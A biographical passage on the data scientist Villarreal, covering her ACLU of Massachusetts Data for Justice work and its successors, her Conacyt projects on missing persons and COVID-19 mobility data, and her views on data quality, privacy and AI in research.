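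Villarreal left Boston's civil rights work for Creative Commons in 2017. ACLUM kept the name Data for Justice, but there is no sign that it kept using her software, ANT. In November 2024, ACLUM had ten public code repositories on GitHub, none of them called ANT. One held a tracker of Boston police incidents, written in the statistical language R, which was probably the closest thing to a successor to the marijuana map. ANT's code may survive elsewhere, since Villarreal had pointed her Harvard audience to a GitHub page about the project.

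The project's present website dates from March 2019, when the ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed readers to it in a post. Lauren Chambers, an astrophysics graduate who joined the organisation that year, maintained the server and site. According to her curriculum vitae (Chambers, 2024), she became its first permanent staff technologist in 2020, whereas Villarreal had done her work on fellowships. Chambers built a tracker of COVID-19 in the state's prisons and jails and a database of police violence. She also analysed Boston's police budget, and Villarreal had shown a prototype tool on that subject at the end of her talk.

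A later project addressed one weakness of the marijuana map, which mixed every kind of incident. For the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Investigating Boston Police Department SWAT Raids from 2012 to 2020*, volunteers and a data scientist from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group extracted information from 262 police reports that computers could not easily read. The analysts separated raids that the police had chosen to carry out, such as drug searches, from responses to emergencies. White non-Hispanic people made up 44.6% of Boston's population and 33.5% of those caught up in the emergencies, but only 6.5% of those caught up in police-initiated raids. This doesn't prove bias, since the police may have had good grounds for particular warrants. But the much wider gap when officers chose where to go is more telling than a map that doesn't separate the incidents.

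By June 2026 the ACLU of Massachusetts listed six interactive tools, 12 reports, 13 data sets and 113 public records requests on the site. In May 2025 the defence lawyer Inna Landsman cited the project's drug-prosecution tool and a 2022 analysis based on it in a filing to the state's highest court, *Application of Appellant-Defendant for Direct Appellate Review* (Landsman, 2025). She used them to show that prosecutors had filed more than 600,000 drug charges in Massachusetts over 11 years. Her client was trying to recover $328 that the state had taken from him in a case tainted by Sonja Farak, the Amherst chemist.

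## Data work for the Mexican government and views on artificial intelligence

Villarreal returned to the Mexican government at the end of 2018, joining Conacyt, the federal council that funded scientific research and postgraduate scholarships. Her contribution there is harder to trace than her work in Boston because the council published its data projects under its own name.

### Her post at Conacyt

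An October 2021 profile on the blog Girl Power in History is the only source that gives a starting date, December 2018. The profile cites nothing, and a stray "4" in the text, apparently a leftover footnote number, suggests that the blogger copied it from elsewhere. But the date is plausible, because Creative Commons announced Villarreal's departure on 4 December 2018, three days after a new president took office and new management took over at Conacyt.

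Her title varies between sources too. She is "Coordinator of Data Sciences" on the blog, "Data Science Project Coordinator" in TecScience and the former "head of data science and engineering" in her XPRIZE biography. The first two are probably translations of the same Spanish title. The third could be a later post or a looser description. She was still at the council during the COVID-19 pandemic, so until at least 2020, but no source gives the date she left. The council became Conahcyt in 2023, when the government added the humanities to its name, and a new science ministry, Secihti, replaced it in 2025.

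### The missing-persons system

According to TecScience, Villarreal designed the National Information Ecosystem for the Search of Missing Persons (ENIPD, from its Spanish initials) in 2019 to help "researchers" collect, generate and analyse data about missing people. "Researchers" may be a translation of *investigadores*, which can also mean investigators, so the system may have been meant for finding particular people rather than studying where disappearances cluster. The TecScience interview doesn't specify which records the system would have held.

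Conacyt built a series of "national information ecosystems", or ENIs, which were public websites that combined data from different institutions, displayed the data in charts and maps, and linked them to collections of documents. Officials and specialists were supposed to use the sites to make decisions. A progress report by Conacyt (2021) listed seven ENIs that were published or still in development at the end of that year. They covered health, food, human security, the environment, water, culture and energy, and none was for missing persons.

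There is no evidence that anyone put Villarreal's system into use. It may have been designed but never finished, or the council may have dropped it, renamed it or passed the design to another agency.

Readers could easily confuse it with Angelus, a separate program that did reach the people searching. In 2021 Conacyt was developing Angelus to organise documents about grave human rights violations by state agents during Mexico's "Dirty War", the government's campaign against insurgents. In June 2024 Conahcyt (2024) announced that it had agreed to formally transfer the software to the National Search Commission, the federal body that looks for missing people. There is no evidence that Villarreal worked on Angelus.

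She told TecScience that in a crisis like this one, data science could be essential for limiting the damage, seeking justice and preventing more disappearances. Prevention is the most ambitious of these aims. Data Cívica, a Mexican organisation that works with data on disappearances, agreed in *A quienes nos faltan* that prevention required evidence-based investigations. But it also called for a profound change in the country's justice institutions, which no information system could achieve alone.

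### COVID-19 and location data

Villarreal "helped coordinate" Conacyt's COVID-19 data work, according to XPRIZE. The phrase suggests that she shared responsibility with others, but it does not show what she built or decided herself.

The council's part is better documented. It hosted the Mexican government's public COVID-19 data site, where anyone could download the databases or plot the course of the epidemic, as *La ciencia de datos en tiempos de la COVID-19* (Campos Delgado, 2021) explains. It also tracked variants of the virus, built a platform for planning the logistics of the vaccination campaign, and coordinated modelling by several research centres and the national statistics institute.

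In the 2025 interview, Villarreal said that location data had helped to show whether there was communication or economic activity between municipalities, and that this had informed policy. Such information is useful to officials because, if thousands of people commute between two towns, closing the shops in only one of them may do little to contain an outbreak. The interview doesn't make clear who carried out the analysis or which decisions it affected.

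The closest published work is a series of mobility reports on the council's website, of which two are known. The first, Conahcyt's *Medición de Movilidad usando Facebook y Twitter* (2020), covers 11 February to 23 April 2020 and also includes data from Google. Its analysts defined mobility as the number of trips between two geographic points, using the finest resolution the data allowed, and then added up the trips within, out of and into each state. The second, *Medición de Movilidad usando Facebook, Google y Twitter* (2020), continued the series to 27 August.

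State totals can't show links between municipalities. If 5,000 people leave a state in one day, the total doesn't show which towns they left or where they went. The council's analysts could perhaps have regrouped the Facebook and Twitter trips by municipality, and they may have done so for officials without publishing the results. They had less freedom with the Google data because the company had already processed it into a final report.

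Phone data also leave people out. Google's mobility figures came only from users who had switched on their location history, as ITAM (2021), a private university in Mexico City, pointed out in its analysis. People without smartphones don't appear, so a poor municipality could look more isolated than it was. Still, ITAM found a strong relationship between these figures and economic variables, which supports Villarreal's view that location data can reveal economic activity, at least at the scale ITAM studied.

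### What AI needs from data

Villarreal set out her views on AI in the 2025 interview and in a book for general readers, *Inteligencia Artificial: El nuevo cerebro electrónico* ("Artificial Intelligence: The New Electronic Brain") (Villarreal, 2024). The 152-page paperback, dated 24 September 2024, covers what AI is, its origins and future, whether it will ever replace people, and privacy and ethics. Villarreal has made no known statement on AI regulation or on extreme risks from AI.

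A 2018 MIT Technology Review profile of Villarreal opens with the argument that AI has no prejudices of its own and picks them up from developers or training data. The argument is the magazine's, and the introduction doesn't quote her. Her own closest comment came a year later, when she warned the BBC that technology could end up automating the status quo.

In the book, she wrote that data is as fundamental to AI as atoms are to matter. According to TecScience, she reasoned that people train models on data, so they need good data to get good models.

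Mexico's COVID-19 deaths show why Villarreal is right about the importance of data quality. The daily figures in the news counted deaths by the date the health ministry received the report. ITAM explained in January 2021 that reports could arrive late because local medical units had to send them in and some patients were still waiting for test results. Sorting deaths by the day they happened gives a better curve, but the most recent days will always be incomplete. A model that treated those days as complete would predict that deaths were about to fall, even in the middle of a wave. A more sophisticated algorithm would not help unless it included information about the delay or had enough older data to learn the pattern. The comparison of data with atoms is slightly misleading, though, because atoms exist whether or not anyone records them, while data depend on what a clinic reports and when.

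She also considers normalisation one of the hardest tasks. Missing-persons records are a good example, because many people can share a name, which makes names harder to match than the docket numbers in the Massachusetts court lists. Mexico City's government faced this kind of task when it looked for missing people. According to El Quintana Roo's *Presentan metodología de búsqueda para personas desaparecidas*, officials merged several lists of missing people into one and compared it with the civil registry, vaccination records, tax payments and other files, presumably because someone who had recently been vaccinated or paid tax might be alive.

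Either kind of mistake could be serious. If a program required identical spelling, it might miss a living person whose surname a clerk had written with an "s" instead of a "z". If it accepted anything similar, a namesake's tax payment could make it look as though a missing man had been found. The city's method had two further steps, individual searches and formal confirmation of each person's whereabouts. These are essential because a match between two files does not prove that someone has been found.

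Villarreal worries about location data for a different reason. It can be used to follow someone over time and work out their habits. If a phone is at one address every night and another every working day, those locations can identify its owner even without a name. Campos Delgado gave the example of contact tracing, which could draw on GPS, Bluetooth, card payments and phone locations, and warned that such close monitoring might carry social risks.

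The council's mobility reports show how hard it is to have both privacy and detail. Adding up trips by state makes it very difficult to pick out one traveller, but it also removes the links between municipalities that Villarreal said were useful. She had faced the same choice with the Boston map, where she blurred the locations. Contact tracing can't give up detail in this way because its purpose is to find out which individuals met.

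### Models and the people who make decisions

Villarreal complained that universities and research centres have simulation models that "aren't connected or in communication with decision-makers". She wanted analysts to connect their work to public policy and to explain their results in terms that judges, lawmakers and journalists could understand. Her experience with the Massachusetts judges probably contributed to this view.

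A project in the Mexican state of Zacatecas has the kind of connection she asked for. Tec de Monterrey, the university that publishes TecScience, trained an AI model on ten years of data from the state prosecutor's office. The model helps identify women at greater risk of further violence, according to Fuentes (2026) in *De identificar un caso a la "antigua"*. The headline contrasts finding one case the old way with detecting up to 25 women at risk.

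This is a real improvement on a model that stays in a university, but the 25 women have only been identified, and whether they become safer depends on what the authorities do next. The data may also miss women who have never reported violence, since they are unlikely to appear in a prosecutor's files. Villarreal's own missing-persons system may be an example of the opposite problem, a design that never reached its intended users.

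### Discrimination in Latin America

Villarreal believes that a project like Data for Justice could reveal important patterns in Latin America. She argued that class there is closely linked to skin colour and poverty, and that poor people have the least access to justice, education, housing and transport. Displaced communities also often have to live where climate change puts them at greater risk. She added that the design of cities reflects many historical biases. If she is right, discrimination should be visible in many kinds of public data, not only police records.

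The link between skin colour and poverty would also make such a project difficult. If a map showed fewer bus routes in districts where most residents were dark-skinned, the planners might have discriminated by colour, or they might have neglected poor districts regardless of colour. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare equally poor districts that differed in skin colour, and there might not be many.

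One of Conacyt's projects could have provided part of the data. At the end of 2021 the council was creating a national information system on indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples, which combined statistical and geographic sources to inform social policy. Analysts could use such a system to compare services in different places but, as with the Boston map, they would still need information about individuals to find out whether a court or school treated two equally poor people differently.

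### AI in research

Data for Justice did not use AI in today's sense, but by 2025 Villarreal was enthusiastic about what AI could add to that sort of work. She said it could automatically search thousands of documents for names, institutions and other categories, and that people could develop models to interpret and explain large sets of data. Her reasoning is partly that much of the evidence about an injustice may be in written reports that nobody has time to read, and an analyst can count or match the names and places extracted from them.

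Angelus is software for people searching for victims of the Dirty War, who have far more documents than they could easily compare by hand. It catalogues sources, extracts data and relates pieces of information to each other, according to Conahcyt (2023). It also stores contradictions. If two documents put the same prisoner in different places on the same day, one may be a mistake or a lie, and a program that kept only one could misdirect a search. Keeping both lets someone who knows the archive judge between them.

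Villarreal had similar hopes for science in general. She expected AI to bring new problems as well as opportunities, but was "very hopeful" that people would go on doing "real science" with its help, and that there would be more of it and of higher quality. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, the philosopher Sabina Leonelli put more emphasis on the human role. She argued that AI can analyse data on an unprecedented scale but doesn't remove the need for theory or human judgement, as ABC Color's *Por qué la teoría científica sigue siendo necesaria* (2026) reported. The two views are compatible, since Villarreal was talking about scientists using AI, not AI working alone.
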